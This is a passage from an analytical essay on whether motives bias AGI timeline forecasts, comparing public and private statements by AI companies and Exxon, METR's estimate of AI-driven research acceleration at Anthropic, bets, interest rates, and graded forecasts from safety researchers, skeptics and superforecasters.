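However, the study can't rule out motivated reasoning, which would also persist through 80 hours of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute itself lists it as a possible reason why the groups converged so little. Participants also said that they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have good judgement, but it could also keep a group from correcting a shared mistake. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

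### Guessing what colleagues think

People may also keep their real timelines to themselves. One person who discusses AI risk noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years in two conversations with people who might be put off by high figures. An ordinary survey would not reveal this pressure if people also softened their survey answers.

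One way to look for it is to ask people to predict their colleagues' answers. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, did this in a survey about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median participant gave a 20% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Most thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so those who expected digital minds early probably expected AGI early too.

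Suppose participants guess that their colleagues will say 20%, and the colleagues actually say 40%. The colleagues may have been understating their estimates in public, or the sample may be unusual. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, so a participant who correctly judged the wider profession could still guess too low for this group. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the same people's survey answers with their earlier public statements.

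Caviola and Saad also cite an earlier survey in which AI researchers and the US public gave the same median date, 2050, for AI with subjective experience, so the large gap between insiders and the public doesn't appear on every question about AI. The better-information and pressure explanations both fit this agreement. Knowing about unreleased models helps much more with predicting what AI will be able to do than whether it will feel anything, and companies have less to gain from claiming that their products are conscious than from claiming that they are capable.

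Comparing groups can therefore show that a proposed motive is too weak to explain a pattern, as it did with the experts and superforecasters, but it can rarely show what caused a gap. Following people as they change jobs would help, but a new employee gains shares, colleagues and access to secret results at about the same time, so a change in their forecasts after joining could come from pressure or information. Following people who leave and sell their shares would reveal more, because they lose the financial interest but keep what they learned.

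## Do private statements, money and conduct match the public claims?

Following people from job to job takes years, but most public figures have already left other evidence of what they believe, in what they tell different audiences and in their choices about money and careers. Someone who tells regulators that AGI is decades away and, in the same month, tells investors that it is almost ready has probably misled one of them. A choice is informative if anyone who didn't hold the belief would expect to lose by making it.

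### What Exxon's scientists expected

Researchers have compared private statements with public claims about climate change, where the forecasts are old enough to check. In 2015 journalists found documents showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the numbers in those documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature forecasts made between 1977 and 2003.

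They compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. One comparison used warming per decade, and the other used warming for a given increase in the heat trapped by greenhouse gases, so that a wrong guess about how much fuel people would burn wouldn't lower a good climate model's score. Allowing for uncertainty, 10 forecasts matched the record on the first measure and 12 on the second. The table compares the forecasts with 18 by academic and government scientists. A skill score of 100% means a perfect forecast, and 0% means one no better than assuming no warming.

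| | ExxonMobil's scientists | Academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

Exxon's executives gave the public a different account. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because "the models simply are not that good". A graph that Exxon's scientists drew in 1982 implies a difference of 1.3°C. Company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. By 2004 it had become detectable, but the company was still saying that uncertainty limited its ability to judge the human role.

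Tillerson spoke 33 years after the graph and may never have seen it, so this mismatch doesn't prove he lied. But the 1982 briefing went to many of Exxon's managers, and a 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they have an interest too, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

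Five of the 12 company documents containing forecasts were published papers, so the company didn't hide its research from other scientists. But what it told specialists differed from what it told everyone else. Outsiders can look for the same difference in AI, although they have few internal documents and no equivalent of the temperature record.

### Anthropic's accounts of its own speed

The closest equivalent so far concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. According to Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. It therefore matters a great deal whether the company describes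 its progress as just below or just above twice that rate.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* had a public version and a private one that the evaluator METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. The table adds two later statements to investors.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Main readers | Position on the factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
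| August | Public risk report | Public and regulators | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | METR | Best estimate just below two, but "plausible we do exceed" it |
| Early November | Securities filing | Investors | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended filing | Investors | Threshold met, because of expected progress |

The two August versions had the same subject and date, so they make a fair comparison. The public sentence agrees with the private best estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But it leaves out the company's doubt, so the reassurance looked firmer than it was. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section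 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic may simply have wanted a short, clear sentence for the public. It also gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism, which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. However, METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

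METR based its own estimate on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On a combined score from many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

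Different definitions could explain part of the gap between METR's figure and the public report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described Anthropic as comparing its speed of progress with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the past. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI made it only about 1.6 times faster than that. Both statements could then be true. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic gave METR a more doubtful account than it gave the public in the same month.

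The filings are harder to interpret. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met its threshold, and that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the evidence showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. Saying so would have invited questions about the August report. But METR's range was wide enough that a careful company could honestly decline to say it had observed a doubling.

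The shift from "not yet" in August to "met" in November would suit a company that wanted to look slow to regulators and fast to investors. We would also expect it if research really was speeding up, or if lawyers wanted the company to disclose every risk before it sold shares. A private estimate from November, to compare with the one from August, would help separate these explanations.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot read

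Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is believable, because a method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to competitors, but it also suits the company. Readers are still better off than with the unnamed organisation in Jessica Taylor's essay, because no outsider had examined that organisation's secret reasons.

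In this case the hidden evidence supported the public warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew privately was alarming, and that outsiders should have believed them. METR's team had expected little acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Amodei's September warning about AI building its successors had been empty advertising, METR should have found slower progress than he implied. Anthropic's formal report understated what Amodei, its chief executive, was soon emphasising in public.

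Anthropic's staff made a much larger claim in informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, estimating that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that it may still be consistent with the company progressing only twice as fast. Better algorithms are just one source of progress, so doubling the total rate might require researchers to find algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner. That is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the match is only weak support because different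 assumptions would have given a very different number.

### What employees and old emails reveal

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. If talk of danger were only a sales technique, we would expect staff to be calmer in private than their leaders are in public. These employees seem at least as worried as their leaders. However, reporters hear mostly from people who want to talk, so we can't infer from the report what the typical employee thinks. The report is also more about safety than about AI timelines.

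Some employees have repeated their worries under their own names. Shultz (2026) reports in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, a colleague who stayed replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%. The colleague added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which is awkward for an employee to write while the company is preparing to sell shares.

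OpenAI's early records show a different kind of mismatch, between its public and private reasons for openness. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that as the company got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it would help with recruitment. OpenAI, which published the email in 2024 after Musk sued it, had presented openness to the public as a principle, so potential recruits got a more flattering account than Musk did. Sutskever also gave safety as a reason for secrecy, and the email suggests that OpenAI's founders took the prospect of powerful AI seriously when they had nothing to sell.

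In the New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Sam Altman, which Alexander quotes, Page Hedley recalls Greg Brockman answering a safety plan with questions about money and winning. The exchange suggests that commercial aims competed with safety in private. But this is one participant's memory of an argument from years earlier, and it doesn't show when anyone expected AGI.

Even a complete set of private records might not reveal exaggeration, because private statements can be distorted too. The president's private briefings on Iraq were as distorted as the public case for war, so the consistency between them proved little.

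### Giving up shares

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later released former employees from such agreements, but he couldn't count on that when he decided. Someone who was only pretending to be worried would probably have signed.

The sacrifice is better evidence that he was worried about OpenAI than that he believed his dates. Someone who expected dangerous AGI in 2045 might also give up money to keep the right to speak. His short timelines could have made the decision easier, because money may matter less to someone who thinks the world is about to change completely, or harder, because OpenAI's shares would be worth more if it were about to build AGI. He went on to lead an organisation known for early dates, so he has gained a reputation that depends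 on them.

Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Shultz points out that Coxon seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months and has offered little hard evidence of what he saw there. The short stay also makes his financial loss uncertain. Employees usually earn their shares over several years, so he may have given up shares he expected to receive rather than ones he already owned.

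In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) expected Coxon to have another well-paid AI safety job within a week. If that was realistic, Coxon gave up less by resigning, though a charity's salary would hardly replace a stake in Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton gave up even less when he left Google in 2023, since he was 75 and had already had a full career.

Resignations also attract more attention than decisions to stay. Most employees kept their jobs and shares, including some who have the same fears as Coxon. Some may think they can do more good inside the company, and others may not want to give up the money. An observer who counted only departures would overestimate how strongly the staff as a whole believe the warnings.

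### Spending on computers

AI companies have committed far more money than any employee could. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. A company that expected AI to stop improving would be reckless to sign such contracts.

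But the commitments don't show that Anthropic expects AGI by any particular date. Suppose a company sees only a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, but thinks that having enough computers by then would be worth $5 trillion if AGI arrived. The expected gain is $1 trillion, which would justify spending $500 billion on computers even though the company thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then. A rival that saw a 60% chance would make the same purchase.

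Competition makes the spending even harder to interpret. If one company buys most of the available chips, the others may be unable to serve their existing customers, so each has a reason to buy early whatever it believes about AGI. Investors also provide much of the money, so executives don't bear the full loss if they are wrong. The length of a company's contracts might be better evidence of what it believes than their size. A company that expected AGI within two years would gain little from locking in cheap computing for year ten, unless it expected to still be selling services in much the same way.

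### Bets on dates

A bet forces both sides to define the event and set a deadline, and the odds imply how confident each side should at least be of winning. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, bet the psychologist Gary Marcus that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if he lost, and Marcus would give $2,000 if he lost. At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

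The stakes are small for people whose reputations depend on being right about AI, and both men gained publicity from the bet as soon as they announced it. Brundage may also have planned to give the money to charity. The bet is still more informative than an interview because it has a deadline, whereas someone who says "soon" in an interview can reinterpret the word later.

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance in 2017. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not destroyed the world by 2030. Assuming Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of disaster by 2030 above about 35%. He usually refuses to give dates, so the bet is a rare hint about his timeline, but it is weak evidence because few people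 would change their plans over $100.

### What investors would do if they expected AGI

Much larger sums depend on interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real (inflation-adjusted) rates would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect to have died by then. Borrowers would have to offer them a higher return, so the test works whether investors expect AGI to go very well or very badly.

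A standard equation gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg + h

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, g is the expected growth in their spending, and h is the yearly chance of a disaster that makes savings useless. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, it would be 11%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%.

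The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US bonds was about −1% in late 2021, 1.5% when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and just under 2% at the end of 2025. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Through the end of 2025, bond investors did not seem confident that AI would transform the economy within a decade, but these figures predate the breakthroughs of 2026.

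Low rates are weaker evidence against a modest chance of early AGI. If investors think there is a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in five years' time, then with the same values as before, the yield on a ten-year bond would rise only from 3% to about 3.7%. Borrowing by governments or to build data centres could easily cause a change that small. Investors who expect AGI might also buy shares in chip makers rather than bet on interest rates. Bond prices can show that a company predicts AGI much earlier than the market does, but the company may know more than the market.

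### Sincere people can be wrong

Karpf accepts that the employees who warn about AI mean what they say, but writes that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". He thinks most people in AI safety belong to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning well, and have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He compares the community's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood.

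The comparison is unkind, but the argument behind it is reasonable. People who share friends, employers and reading lists can make the same mistake, so a hundred of them giving the same date may be little more evidence than one. Their willingness to give up money doesn't solve this, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Air Force officers sincerely believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds more missiles than it did.

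However, Karpf doesn't show that the community is wrong, which would require examining its evidence, such as the benchmark results and METR's estimate of how fast research is moving. His argument also applies to skeptics such as Yann LeCun, who probably mean what they say too. Exxon's scientists believed their internal forecasts, but the forecasts deserve trust because they matched 40 years of temperature records.

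## Do errors and revisions run the way motives predict?

Some AI forecasts can already be checked against what happened, though there is nothing like the 40 years of temperature records available for judging Exxon's forecasts. A forecaster who gains from predicting early dates should be too early repeatedly, whereas an unbiased forecaster should be too late about as often as too early.

Revisions provide another test, which can be applied before the outcome is known. Honest forecasters can't expect their own probability to rise or to fall. If someone says there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 but expects to say 40% next year, they have reason to say 40% now. This applies only to forecasters' expectations of themselves, and an outsider with better information may well predict which way they will move.

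### How far an honest forecast should move

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a rule about how much people should change their minds. They measure total movement by summing the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. If the forecaster handles evidence correctly and eventually learns the outcome, the expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is the first probability.

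For a forecast of 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing until the deadline. The forecast then has a 30% chance of rising to 100%, a squared change of 0.49, and a 70% chance of falling to 0%, a squared change of 0.09. The average is 0.21. Now suppose that a progress report halfway through will move the forecast to either 60% or 0%, with equal chances. Either move adds 0.09. If the forecast moves to 60%, it can be expected to add another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 by the deadline. That happens half the time, so it adds 0.12 on average, and the total is again 0.21.

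If a forecaster goes from 30% to 60% and back, does the same again, and then falls to 0%, the squared changes total 0.45, more than twice the expected amount. A forecaster who handles evidence properly can still reach that total by chance. Augenblick and Rabin would need a total of at least 2.69, or about 30 swings of 30 points each, to be 95% confident that a forecaster who started at 50% was mishandling evidence. They also show that a single forecast that barely moves can never prove mishandling.

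The rule becomes useful when someone has made many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Few of them could have had a stake in most of the events, so excess movement looks more like a habit than a sign of a motive.

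A motivated forecaster would more often drift steadily towards the answer they want, which the rule can miss. If somebody moves from 50% to 75% on every question, the amount of movement looks normal, although honest forecasts should not all move in the same direction. Augenblick and Rabin note that a test aimed at a known target would probably detect motivated beliefs better.

AI forecasters also tend to publish dates instead of probabilities, and dates have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of revisions to an expected value is suspicious on its own, because some honest beliefs would make that series likely. Median dates have the same problem. To apply the rule to AGI, we need every probability a forecaster has given for AGI by one fixed date.

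### Always ten years away

A forecaster can keep saying in good faith that AGI is ten years away, though critics often take the repetition as proof of bad faith. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of AGI in any given year is 7%. The chance of getting through ten years without it is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, so the median is about ten years away. If AGI hasn't arrived after a decade, the chance in each future year is still 7%, and the median is again about ten years away. There is a 23% chance that AGI would not arrive for two decades, and a forecaster who said "ten years" throughout that time would have been right to say so.

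The same forecaster's probability for a fixed date would shrink from 25% with four years to go to 20%, 14% and then 7% over the next three years. The forecaster could see in advance that these downward revisions were the most likely course. But each year there is also a 7% chance of a jump to 100%, which exactly balances the small falls. A run of small revisions in one direction is therefore normal when the alternative is one large revision in the other.

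In reality nobody knows the yearly chance, so every year without AGI is some evidence that it is low. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains a forecasting model that allows for this. In the simplest version, the chance of AGI next year is

1 / (1/f + n)

where f is the chance we would have given for the first year and n is the number of years that have passed without success. Open Philanthropy, which published the original model, also lets the user choose how quickly the chance should fall. The table starts both forecasters at a median of about ten years.

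| Years that have passed without AGI | Median wait if the yearly chance is known to be 7% | Median wait if it is unknown and f is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | About 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 | About 10 years | 30 years |

Forecasters who aren't sure of the yearly chance that advanced AI arrives should push their predicted date back sharply if it doesn't arrive, unless they learn something else that brings the date closer. They can point to the yearly improvement in AI models as evidence of that kind. If a forecaster keeps repeating "ten years", we should ask what they have learned since they first said it.

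### Three decades of warnings about Iran's bomb

Politicians and officials have been predicting an Iranian nuclear weapon since the 1980s. Opinio Juris' *Yet Another Estimate of When Iran Will Have the Bomb* (2013) and The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* collected many of their warnings. The table lists some that included dates.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Latest date |
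|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Alan Cranston, US senator | A weapon in seven years | 1991 |
| 1992 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament | Ability to produce a bomb in three to five years | 1997 |
| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israeli foreign minister | A nuclear warhead by 1999 | 1999 |
| 1995 | US and Israeli officials, to The New York Times | A bomb in less than five years | 2000 |
| 2013 | Israel's government | Nuclear capability in two or three years | 2016 |

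When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Iran was not known to have built a bomb. All the forecasts of a finished weapon were too early, as we would expect if the forecasters wanted to alarm people. According to IBTimes UK, Netanyahu said in 1992 that the threat "must be uprooted by an international front headed by the US", so he had a reason to make it sound close.

A constant yearly chance doesn't explain this record well. If an Iranian bomb had always been about four years away, the yearly chance would have been about 16%, and the chance of no bomb between 1992 and 2013 would have been under 3%. But three other explanations are possible. One is that the forecasts described the worst case. The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset* quotes a defence of planning for the worst possible scenario, which argues that only an institute in the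 West can safely go by what is most probable. That justifies preparing early, but not presenting the worst case as the forecast.

Some of the forecasts, including Netanyahu's, were also about when Iran would be able to produce a bomb. That is much harder to check than whether Iran has built one, because a country can have the ability without using it. Finally, sanctions, sabotage and the 2015 nuclear agreement slowed Iran down. A warning that leads people to prevent a danger will look like a false alarm afterwards. Forecasts of AGI that assume no government slowdown will be just as hard to grade if governments respond to them by slowing development.

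The lists are also selective, because their compilers were looking for alarming predictions. Officials in the Clinton administration disputed the five-year estimate in 1995, and a list of their statements would look quite different. Some of the alarming claims were not forecasts. In 1992 a task force of House Republicans said there was "98 percent certainty" that Iran already had virtually all the parts for two or three weapons.

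### What AI could do by late 2026

To grade forecasts about AI, we need an agreed measure of what it can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

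The doubling time of this trend is more reliable than the time horizons it is based on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, getting from 3 minutes to 30 was also much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

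AI was weaker where answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI was solving problems that had defeated people for decades. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published in September 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shape of spaces.

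### Company leaders

Elon Musk has the most one-sided record of any company leader. In almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he said that Tesla's cars would be fully self-driving within about a year. If one year had been the correct median every time, the chance of waiting ten years would be about one in a thousand. Musk had a motive to say this, since Tesla sells more cars if buyers believe it, but people also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

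Amodei's record is much less clear. In 2023 he said something close to AGI was two to three years away, and some 20 months later he again said two to three years. Critics found the repetition suspicious, but it is weak evidence either way. If the correct median was two and a half years both times, there was about a 63% chance that no such system would arrive in those 20 months.

In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too early for the software industry as a whole, although by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

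Anthropic's most important forecast is still pending. The company expects a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI may already meet that standard in mathematics, but METR's results suggest that it doesn't yet in work that depends on judgement. In June 2026 Amodei estimated that it would take another year or two, which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028, so his date seems to have moved later by several months even as the company prepared to sell shares. Someone adjusting dates to please investors would have had more reason to keep the earlier one.

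The forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, which fits the commercial motive. But they come from only two people, and critics remember them partly because they failed. Demis Hassabis said in 2018 that AGI was nowhere close, but he gave no date, so nobody can count his statement as a forecast that was too late.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

Safety forecasters have made more checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions for 2025 in their scenario. They estimated that progress overall was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. They had expected the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

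Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, so they could have chosen a flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a pace of 75%, or 84% using the median. They reported these higher figures but used the lower, category-based one as their headline, which counts in their favour.

Their predictions for 2025 were therefore too early on the whole, which we would expect from either a wish to alarm people or an honest mistake. Their later revisions are more informative, and the table shows how Kokotajlo's forecasts changed. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one it would rather keep than all its human researchers.

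| Date of revision | Milestone | Old forecast | New forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | Later |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Slightly sooner | Earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 | Probably in 2027 | Earlier |

Kokotajlo moved his date later when progress was slower than he expected, even though this took it further from the year in his scenario's title. His three revisions since then have all moved the date earlier, but three honest revisions in a row will all go the same way about a quarter of the time.

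The reasons for each change matter more than the count. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), most of the reasons for the April change were new measurements. For instance, the forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time because METR's updated data showed faster growth. However, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. A wish to be proved right could most easily have influenced the result through this personal judgement.

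The November change came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. On this question, people known for predicting early dates had underestimated the speed of progress. The size of their error is uncertain because METR's range for the overall rate was wide.

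Other safety forecasters have also missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that progress had been slower than in a very fast scenario he had taken seriously. In that scenario, models would already have had time horizons of eight hours, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. For 2026 he made the opposite error, expecting much less acceleration than METR found.

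### Ajeya Cotra's estimates

By her own account, Ajeya Cotra's forecasts have mostly been too late. In 2020 she gave a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world, and two years later she revised it to about 2040. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that her premises were clearly false and, when pressed for a direction, said that her dates were too late. Her revision went the way he predicted, but this doesn't show that she was dishonest, since he started from different beliefs and nobody yet knows which of them was closer.

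Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easier to grade. In January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

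METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November was very close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. Her revised guess looks too high by a factor of almost four, more than the measurement error ErnestScribbler found. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR used new tasks and measured only public models, and she had warned that the horizon might become impossible to measure. But the March model's estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so she had made a large change based on a very uncertain number. Overreaction to one striking result explains this at least as well as a motive does.

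### Skeptics

Skeptics' predictions are harder to grade because many have no deadline, or one that is decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main effects of AI to take decades, a prediction nobody can refute in 2026. The skeptical predictions that can already be checked are mostly about what a technique could never do, and these have a poor record. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun worked at Meta at the time, and Meta was itself investing in language models, so a commercial motive explains this error poorly.

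METR's November results also count against some economists' argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of this view. He still thinks the shortage could matter later.

People who expect AGI soon have also predicted slowdowns. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026 that gave a median of three years until AGI, forecast that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to the tenfold annual growth in the post's title.

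Skeptics were right about some near-term claims. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo 2025) pointed out that *AI 2027*'s published graph required a time horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. One commenter couldn't see how any model would be eight times better by December. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted. But the graph contained an error, and progress was on schedule compared with the curve their model should have produced.

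### Forecasters with little at stake

If motives caused most of the errors, forecasters with no stake in AI should have done best. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts predicted how well AI would do on several tests. The institute has since graded the forecasts that came due in mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

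| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

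Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every question. They had the least to gain from any particular answer, so a series of misses in one direction can't by itself be evidence of a motive. They were probably relying on the usual pace of change, which is normally sensible. A year after the Olympiad result they had thought so unlikely, AI was solving problems professional mathematicians could not.

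The tournament's longer forecasts have not resolved yet. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2081. Metaculus forecasters have moved further, with their median falling from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026, according to the newsletter *AGI Timelines*. Honest forecasters shouldn't be able to predict such a long drift in their own forecasts. But different people were answering by the end, and the release of ChatGPT surprised many of them. The drift suggests that the crowd reacted too slowly to evidence, which is the opposite of the lean towards early dates that Hoga and Lehmann found on the same platform.

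### Ability, revenue and real work

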